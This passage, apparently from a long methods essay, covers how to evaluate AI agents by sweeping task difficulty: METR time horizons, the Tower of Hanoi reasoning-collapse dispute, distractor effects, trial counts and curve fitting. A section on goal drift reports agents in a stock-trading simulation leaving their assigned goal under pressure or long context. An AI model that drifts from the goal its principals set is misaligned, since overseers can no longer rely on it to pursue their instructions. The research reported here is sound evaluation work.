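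Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and estimated the multiple of a task's length at which one run is as likely to succeed as two runs at the original length are to both succeed. If the failure rate is constant, the multiple is 2. On METR's newer set of tasks, the median estimate is about 1.6, which points to a rising rate. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate.

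The evidence for a rising rate is less secure. Runs that start together may share a technical problem and agree too often, which would look like a rising rate. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches. On the original tasks, the 95% interval was still below 2 for all five of the strongest agents. On the newer tasks, it was below 2 for three out of five. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had completed while being timed, it was below 2 for none out of ten.

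This also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. We can't test this with METR's data because each task has only one length. Longer tasks may be harder for agents in ways that the time a human needs doesn't capture. METR's curve is therefore more like the maze regression than a true sweep, because the task changes whenever the length does.

### Lengthening generated tasks

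*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) is closer to a true sweep. The study recorded 10,664 runs on program-generated tasks of different lengths. For each pairing of a model with a kind of task, it compared three possible curves for how success changes with task length. An exponential decline fitted best in 28 of the 36 pairings. The other eight had a threshold, with strong models succeeding almost every time up to a critical length.

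This supports Ord's model within a single kind of task, although the study compared it only with a threshold and a straight line, not with a failure rate that changes gradually. The speed of decline also differed between kinds of task, in an order that was fairly consistent across models. Pooling these tasks would make the failure rate appear to fall even if it were constant within each kind. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models' accuracy per step doesn't stay constant over long sequences, and that models may correct their own mistakes. A constant rate is therefore at best an approximation, even in controlled tests.

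### The longest tasks

METR's data are weakest for longer tasks, which seem the most likely to tell these models apart. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In the newer set, 31 of the 228 tasks take at least 8 hours, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of those (METR, 2026).

A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Nearly all the difference comes from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them.

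The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, although both fit the existing data about equally well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### A collapse in puzzles

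Puzzles avoid some of these problems because researchers can enlarge a puzzle without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In one of their four puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The other three involve swapping colored checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and ferrying people across a river.

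The team collected 25 answers per model at each size, discarded those in the wrong format, and checked every move with a simulator. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero at a different size for each model. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near the collapse, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit.

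Part of the collapse may come from the choice of dose. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so if every move has the same chance of going wrong, an extra disk roughly squares the success rate. With an error rate of 1% per move:

| Disks | Moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Plotted against disks, this looks like a collapse, but nothing about the model changes between 5 disks and 9.

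The positions of the errors are evidence against this explanation. With 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. If that is the average and every move is equally risky, the error rate is about 2.5% per move, and a model would solve fewer than half of the 5-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, whereas a constant error rate would put the first error at about the same place in both. The models apparently do something different, or do the same thing less accurately, when the puzzle is larger, and the error positions are stronger evidence of this than the collapse itself.

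### Unsolvable puzzles and unfinished lists

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiment's design caused the collapse. The clearest error was in the river puzzle, where pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the original experiment counted these trials as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle is solvable if and only if the boat holds at least four people or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, where k is the boat's capacity.

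Shojaee and colleagues removed the infeasible trials in a revised version. They point out that most models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Those trials therefore extended the flat part of the curve but did not cause the drop.

Lawsen's other objection was that long solutions exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. The revised version also drops puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, where a full solution takes fewer than 3,000 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that this is well below the limit.

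An earlier draft of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain even this by assuming that models write out the full list of moves so far at every step, which would put the limit at 6 or 7 disks. The prediction nearly matched the observed collapse, but readers pointed out that models don't write their solutions that way. Even a precise match between a predicted and an observed threshold doesn't explain a failure if the assumption behind the prediction is false.

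Lawsen now argues that the models choose to stop early. In one recorded answer, a model wrote that it would leave out the remaining moves "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first error usually comes long before the end of the solution. This rebuts Lawsen's argument only if that error is an illegal move, because a list that breaks off after 40 moves also fails at that point. Counting illegal moves and unfinished lists separately would show how much of the collapse each explains.

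Both sides also changed what the models had to do. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution method in the prompt, so they only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the method, in both the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle.

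These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. The models could state a method for the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't, or didn't, carry it out over hundreds of moves. Whether that is a limit on reasoning depends partly on whether carrying out a known method counts as reasoning. A correct program is also weak evidence of understanding, since Shojaee and colleagues expect the training data to include standard solutions.

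Randomness in the models' choice of words doesn't explain the collapse either. When the team removed it for DeepSeek-R1, accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi reached zero at 8 disks. With the randomness, accuracy was still 18.2% at 8 disks and reached zero at 9.

The number of moves doesn't measure difficulty consistently across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not the 11-move river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river puzzles are rarer on the web, so the model may have seen few of them. If so, its success on the Tower of Hanoi might partly come from remembered solutions, a kind of shortcut. The team didn't test this, but changing the rules while keeping the number of moves the same would be one way to test it.

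### Counting distractors

Adding irrelevant statements to a question should leave the correct answer unchanged. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) varies the number of such statements with a benchmark called GSM-DC. Each item is a math problem built from a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which others. This lets the researchers set the number of reasoning steps and the number of distractors separately, and lets a program check every step of the model's answer.

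The error rate E rose roughly as a power of the number of distractors m:

$$E(m)\approx c\,m^{\delta}$$

The exponent δ was larger for problems that needed more reasoning steps. A power law has no threshold, and doubling the number of distractors always multiplies the error rate by the same factor, 2^δ. With δ = 0.5, for example, going from 1 distractor to 4 would double the error rate, and so would going from 4 to 16.

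The exponent is evidence about how the effects of distractors combine. If each distractor had a small, independent chance of causing an error, the error rate would at first grow in proportion to their number, giving an exponent near 1. An exponent well below 1 would mean that the first few distractors cause most of the added errors. But the exponent can't show how distractors cause these errors, because a model might use a distractor in its solution or might just calculate less accurately when the prompt is cluttered.

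The step-by-step check can distinguish these cases, and the study found both. The distractors affected which quantities the model selected, and selecting an irrelevant one looks like a shortcut, such as always using every number in the question. They also affected the model's arithmetic, and wrong arithmetic on the right quantities looks more like general degradation.

Part of the effect may be mechanical. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to words that have appeared in the prompt, even when the text is on an unrelated topic or consists of random tokens. Such text also slightly lowered the score that most of the models gave the correct answer. False statements distracted the models more than true ones, so the content of the text also matters.

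Adding distractors also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length might cause errors on its own. Evaluators can check this by adding the same amount of text with no usable quantities. If accuracy falls only when the added text contains quantities, length isn't the cause. Evaluators can also test whether training reduces the errors. In the GSM-DC study, models trained on problems with difficult distractors became more robust, including on kinds of problems they weren't trained on, so at least some of the errors came from behavior that training could change.

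### Drifting away from a goal

As an agent works, its context grows to include all the text it has read and written so far. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) studies whether agents keep to their assigned goal as this context grows beyond 100,000 tokens. It defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline, either when other goals compete for the agent's attention or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end.

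All the agents drifted more in settings that required them to adapt over a long period and put pressure on them to abandon the goal. The team's follow-up experiments suggested that drift rises with context length because agents become more likely to continue patterns in the text as the context grows. An agent that has long been buying one type of stock, for example, may keep buying it because that continues the pattern in the record so far. The rise in drift alone would also fit an agent that had lost track of its instructions in the mass of text, or one that had taken up a different goal.

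This behavior is closer to a shortcut than to either explanation. Continuing the pattern in the transcript works while the task stays the same, but fails when the agent has to do something different. The behavior also resembles pursuing the old goal, because the agent keeps acting competently toward it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in the stock-trading simulation that Arike and colleagues introduced. The agents receive accurate stock data and can look up emissions data, while news and messages from stakeholders pressure them to act against the assigned goal. In one 32-step version, the agent first pursues a temporary goal and then has to return to its true one.

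At the end of the temporary phase, most of the newer models could identify their true goal, but they varied in how well they stuck to it. This is evidence against simple forgetting, at least in those models. When an agent names the right goal but keeps working toward the old one, it is harder to tell whether it now has another goal or is repeating a habit, since both lead to the same trades.

The study also had models continue from the context of a goal-switching simulation. Many drifted, and more so after longer simulations, which suggests that the accumulated context itself can cause drift. Evaluators could test whether an agent has adopted the old goal or is just repeating a pattern by changing the market so that the old goal requires different trades. Only an agent that had adopted the old goal would switch to those trades.

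## Telling a step from a slope with limited trials

The robot policy π0.5 succeeded in 59.5% of trials when Singh and Kanjilal moved the object 14 cm, and in 39.5% when they moved it 21 cm. They tested no distances in between. If one of their ten tasks always succeeded at 14 cm and always failed at 21 cm, the change from success to failure could occur within a millimeter or be spread over nearly 7 cm.

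### How closely to space the doses

A sweep can't show that a transition is narrower than the gap between two neighboring doses. A sensible sweep starts with a coarse pass over the whole range, then adds closely spaced doses where the failure rate changes.

Repeatedly halving the gap finds a sharp threshold quickly. Three more doses narrow a 7 cm gap to less than 1 cm. But halving says little about how wide the transition is, because that requires several doses inside it and a few on either side. For a logistic failure curve with steepness k, the failure rate rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of

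$$w=\frac{2\ln 9}{k}\approx\frac{4.4}{k}$$

With k = 0.5 per maze square, the transition is w = 8.8 squares wide, and a sweep in steps of one square puts eight or nine doses inside it. With k = 5, w is 0.88 squares, so the same sweep puts at most one dose inside the transition, which is too few to distinguish this curve from a vertical step.

The fine pass should use new trials, including at the two coarse doses on either side of the change. Evaluators usually run the fine pass on the steepest part of the coarse curve, which is often steepest partly by chance. Reusing the old trials would tend to make the change look steeper than it is.

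### How many trials each dose needs

If n independent trials each succeed with probability p, the 95% margin of error on the measured success rate is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 6.9 percentage points with 200 trials. This matches the "at most 0.07" that Singh and Kanjilal report. With the 20 trials they ran per task, it is 22 points.

Comparing two doses takes more care, since both measurements are noisy. Suppose the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of finding the difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of trials needed at each dose is approximately

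$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For 60% against 40%, this is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 trials per dose. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the cost:

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per dose |
|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 55% and 45% | 389 |

Telling a step from a slope can take fewer trials than these numbers if the extra doses are in the right place. Suppose success is 90% at one end of a gap and 10% at the other. A third of the way across, the rate would be about 63% on a straight slope, but either 90% or 10% with a step. Telling 63% from 90% takes about 36 trials, and telling it from 10% takes fewer. Adding hundreds of trials at the two ends wouldn't help, because the step and the slope have the same rates there.

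A perfect score also has a margin of error. If an agent never fails in n trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, so 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

### Repeating the same trial

More trials make the average more precise, but an average can slope even when every task in it fails suddenly, as in the example of the ten invented robot-arm tasks. The same problem arises in research on animal learning. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces the objection to averaging back to the 1930s and says that group averages obscure how quickly many animals go from naive to expert. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) examined animals one at a time and argued that the smooth group curve hides abrupt changes in individuals.

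Individual curves aren't always abrupt, though. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion and fitted a curve to each rat's responses. Responding often started late but then increased relatively gradually. A second model, in which learning grows smoothly from the first trial but affects behavior only once it passes a threshold, fitted each rat's data equally well. So even a clean individual curve with a late start doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the animal.

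An evaluator can look for hidden steps by fixing each task instance (the same task, layout and starting state) and running it, say, ten times at each dose. Suppose the average success rate at some dose is 60%. If each instance either always succeeds or always fails at that dose, about 60% of them will succeed on all ten runs and the rest on none. If every instance has a 60% chance of success on every run, about 90% of them will succeed on four to eight runs, and fewer than 1% will succeed on all ten or none.

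Real results will often fall between these extremes. Let m be the number of repeats, p the average success rate and V the variance of the instances' measured success rates. Then

$$V=p(1-p)\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

where ρ is 0 if all instances have the same chance of success and 1 if each is all or nothing. In the example, the standard deviation between instances would be 15 points with ρ = 0 and 49 points with ρ = 1. A measured value of 33 points would give a ρ of about 0.4, meaning that some instances are much easier than others but many are uncertain.

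Ten repeats are useful for judging a particular instance, but two per instance are enough to tell ρ = 0 from ρ = 1. At 60% success, two runs of the same instance agree 52% of the time if ρ is 0 and always if ρ is 1. With a fixed budget, testing 50 instances twice is often better than testing 10 instances ten times.

If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, ten runs of the same instance will give the same result, so every instance will appear to succeed every time or never. Shifting the starting state by a millimeter or two between runs avoids this. Infeasible trials also produce a cluster at zero success, so the evaluator has to remove them first.

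Clustering at a single dose shows only that the instances differ. To see a step, the evaluator has to follow the same instances across closely spaced doses and check that each goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing. Finding a step still doesn't identify the cause, since a replayed movement, a proxy goal and a strict pass mark can each produce one.

### Fitting a curve despite stray errors

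Psychologists who study perception have a standard tool for measuring where a response changes and how quickly. They show an observer stimuli of different strengths and fit a psychometric function, an S-shaped curve relating performance to strength. Adapted to failure rates, with a logistic function as the S-shape, it is

$$F(d)=\lambda+(1-\lambda-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(d-d_0)}}$$

Here d₀ is the location of the change and k is its steepness. The lapse rate λ covers failures unrelated to the dose, such as a dropped object. The parameter γ covers successes that happen however large the dose, such as coins an agent touches by accident.

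Leaving out the lapse rate can badly distort the estimated slope. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) gives an example in which an observer tries to detect a faint image in six blocks of 50 trials. The fitted slope is 1.045 before the last trial, which uses the strongest stimulus. On that trial the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, that one error cuts the slope to 0.560. If the lapse rate is also fitted, the slope is 1.062 and the estimated lapse rate is 1.4%.

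A steep curve that makes no allowance for lapses predicts almost certain success far from the threshold. If an error occurs there, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make that error less improbable. A few stray failures at small doses can therefore make a step look like a slope, much as failures on very short tasks flattened METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

Wichmann and Hill kept the lapse rate λ between 0 and 0.06 because they expected human observers to lapse rarely. That upper limit may be too low for some agents. Trials at a dose of zero give a direct estimate of λ. For RageVLA, which failed in 3.5% of trials with the objects in their usual places, the estimate would be about 0.035.

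The alternative to this logistic curve is a step, with failure rate λ below some dose and 1 − γ above it. A logistic curve with a very large k is practically a step, so it always matches the trials used for fitting at least about as well as a step does. A fair comparison is to fit both models to some of the trials and then check which one gave higher probabilities to the outcomes of the rest.

Suppose that at a dose near the change, the fitted slope predicts a 25% failure rate and the fitted step predicts 5%. If 5 of 20 held-out trials fail, the ratio of the two probabilities is

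$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.05}\right)^{5}\left(\frac{0.75}{0.95}\right)^{15}\approx 90$$

in favor of the slope. If only one trial fails, the ratio is about 18 to 1 in favor of the step. Without any doses inside the transition, the two models make nearly the same predictions and the comparison ends in a tie.

Which trials to hold out depends on the question. To find out whether each instance has its own step, the evaluator should fit a separate step location for each instance and hold out some repeats of each. To find out whether the curve also describes new tasks, she should hold out whole instances. Splitting trials at random would put repeats of the same instance in both the fitted and held-out data, which would overstate how well the model predicts new tasks.

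### Jumps that come from the score

A pass mark can also create a step, as in the grasping example. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this point about sudden gains in language models. Suppose a model has to add two numbers, and the answer has ten digits. One score is the share of digits the model gets right, and another counts only answers that are right in full. If errors in the digits are independent, the two scores are related like this:

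| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first column rises in equal increments, while the second barely changes at first and then rises sharply near the end. This happens because errors compound across digits, as they did across steps in the earlier example.

Some jumps remain under smoother scores, including the tipping point in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary.

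A formula for detecting jumps can fail too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* criticizes a formula that researchers had used to argue that most measures show no sudden gains. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula's result would fall below its cutoff for a jump, despite the 70-point rise between the last two.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that accepts part of both positions. They trained hundreds of small language models to add numbers, changing only the model size and the training seed, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups depending on whether they had learned to handle longer numbers. The split remained when the team scored the models on a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted digit instead of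 on exact answers. The share of models that had learned to handle longer numbers rose gradually with size.

Someone who trains one model per size may therefore see a jump if one model is from the other group and the next size up is from the successful group. The jump is real for those two models, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. In a similar counting task, the team could pick one seed whose results jumped with size and another whose results rose almost linearly.

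For a robot arm, a continuous score could be the distance between the gripper and the object when the gripper closes. Evaluators should look at the distance in each trial, because averaging it over two groups of trials produces a smooth curve again.

### Episodes, task instances and seeds

Two hundred trials can mean 200 different things or ten things repeated 20 times. The 7-point margin for π0.5 is correct if the question is how well it does on those ten tasks. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, what matters is how similar the trials of one task are to each other. With m trials per task and ρ now measuring how far each task is all or nothing, n trials are worth only

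$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 trials are worth about 19 and the margin grows to 22 points. If every task is all or nothing, they are worth 10 and the margin is about 31 points. Running each task another hundred times would hardly change this, but adding tasks would.

Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA with one seed and tested it in 12,000 episodes for their main results. That is plenty of episodes for describing that agent, but a claim that their training recipe produces robust agents would need more seeds.

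| Claim | What the evaluator needs more of |
|---|---|
| This agent fails this task half the time at 14 cm | Episodes |
| This agent fails beyond 20 cm on tasks of this kind | Task instances |
| This training recipe produces agents that fail beyond 20 cm | Training seeds |

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the agents differ. If half of them learn the intended goal and half learn a proxy, the agents from three seeds will all learn the same one a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that 10% of agents show, an evaluator needs 29 seeds. Agents with the same training have differed widely, for example in which colors they preferred.

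Training a large model many times takes a lot of compute. To reduce it, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layer at random in 80 different ways and trained each copy further. When 10% of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, some copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam and others scored 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the split mostly separates copies that had learned to answer in the right format from those that hadn't. It is weaker evidence that knowledge also comes all or nothing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten complete training runs at each of five model sizes and found that abilities also appear abruptly and at random during training.

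Zhao and colleagues note that the starting values one seed produces at two model sizes have no meaningful relation. The agents in a training-side sweep therefore can't be treated as one agent followed over time, even if they all share a seed number. The average over seeds can also fall and then rise again. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

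### What the area under a curve leaves out

Researchers who compare many systems often reduce each curve to one number, such as the area under it. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) did this for networks that turn microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers. They trained simple classifiers on those numbers to distinguish tissue types, such as tumor and normal tissue. In the training data, they raised the correlation between the tissue type and the hospital that supplied the sample from 0 to 1. At 1, a classifier could get every training example right just by recognizing the hospital's staining or scanner. They kept the size of the training set and the share of each tissue type and hospital the same, and their main test used balanced data, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help.

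The team first had to fix a problem with an existing summary, which averages the percentage loss of accuracy. A fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% both count as a loss of 16.7%. If guessing gives 50%, however, the first classifier has lost everything it had learned and the second has lost about a third. Grisi and colleagues therefore divide the change by the original accuracy above chance:

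$$g(V)=\frac{a(V)-a(0)}{a(0)-\pi}$$

where a(V) is the accuracy at correlation V and π is the accuracy of guessing. Their score is the area under g from V = 0 to V = 1.

This corrects for the starting point, but any area measure doesn't preserve the curve's shape. Suppose one classifier steadily loses 40% of its above-chance accuracy by V = 1, while a second loses nothing until V = 0.8 and then drops to guessing. Both have an area of −0.2, though only the second has a threshold and fails completely. Li's model of a classifier with two cues predicts a sudden switch in this kind of sweep. The area couldn't confirm or refute that prediction, but the full curves, which Grisi and colleagues also plot, could.

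Because calculating g involves dividing by the above-chance accuracy, noise can have a large effect on g when accuracy starts close to chance. One network's classifiers started at 54.8% on samples from a new source, where guessing gives 50%, so a change of one percentage point in accuracy moves g by about 21 points.

An area score is still good enough for ranking systems. Across three balanced test sets, it had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 with the team's measure of how strongly a network groups samples by biology instead of by hospital. To diagnose why a system fails, evaluators need to publish the success count at every dose, and anyone can calculate the area from those counts.

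### Sweeping other factors as controls

A flat curve along one factor can make an agent look more generally competent than it is. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) retested two networks that earlier researchers had praised for solving mazes much larger than those they were trained on. Each network receives an image of a maze and returns an image of the shortest path. It applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run more steps on a larger maze.

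Both networks were trained on 9 by 9 mazes. In the sweep over maze size, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99, while PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59 by 59 and then got worse. Someone who saw only this sweep could easily conclude that DT-Net had learned a general method for solving mazes.

The team then varied two other properties that had been constant in training. The starting square had always been a dead end, with one open neighbor. When it could have more than one, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. The share of failures stayed roughly the same in larger mazes. The training mazes had also contained no loops. When the team added loops, both networks' accuracy dropped rapidly, and giving DT-Net more steps didn't help.

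The failures with loops suggested a specific rule called dead-end filling, in which a solver blocks off every dead end, then the new dead ends this creates, until only the route is left. The method works in any maze without loops, but it can't remove a loop, because a loop has no dead end. The team programmed this method and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two agreed 98.8% of the time, including on wrong answers.

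That agreement is much stronger evidence than the steep drop in accuracy, which many other weaknesses could have caused. It still isn't a complete explanation, because dead-end filling also works when the starting square has several neighbors, where DT-Net often fails. Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may cause the failures. But nothing in the experiment shows the network pursuing a different goal, so a rule that gives the right answer in every training maze and the wrong one elsewhere is closer to a shortcut.

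The team also varied the setting that controls the number of loops in the training mazes. Raising it from 0 to just 0.01 produced a surprising jump in overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. The team thought the network might have switched to another method, but they couldn't identify one, and the new networks were worse at larger mazes. The evidence for a switch is weak here because it consists only of the shape of the curve.

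Control sweeps are most useful for factors that were constant in training and for which the rival explanations predict different results. For a robot arm that may be replaying a movement, sweeping the arm's starting position is more useful than sweeping the color of the table.

### A protocol to write down before the first trial

1. **Rival predictions.** For each explanation, write down the dose at which failures should begin, how wide the transition should be and where failed trials should end. If two explanations agree on all of these, change the test before running it.
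2. **Outcome split.** Define each of the three outcomes in measurable terms. For a displaced object, the proxy outcome could be the gripper closing within 3 cm of the old position. Choose a graded score as well, and mark infeasible trials before seeing any results.
3. **Doses and trials.** Fix the coarse doses, the rule for placing the fine ones, and the numbers of task instances, repeats and seeds. For the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, eight doses 1 cm apart across the gap where each task changes, with ten repeats each, would take 800 trials. Singh and Kanjilal used 1,000 for the five displacements along x.
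4. **Analysis.** Choose the curves to compare, the trials to hold out and the control sweeps.
5. **Stopping rule.** Set the total number of trials in advance, or plan a few interim checks with a stricter cutoff. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, will report a nonexistent difference about 14% of the time.
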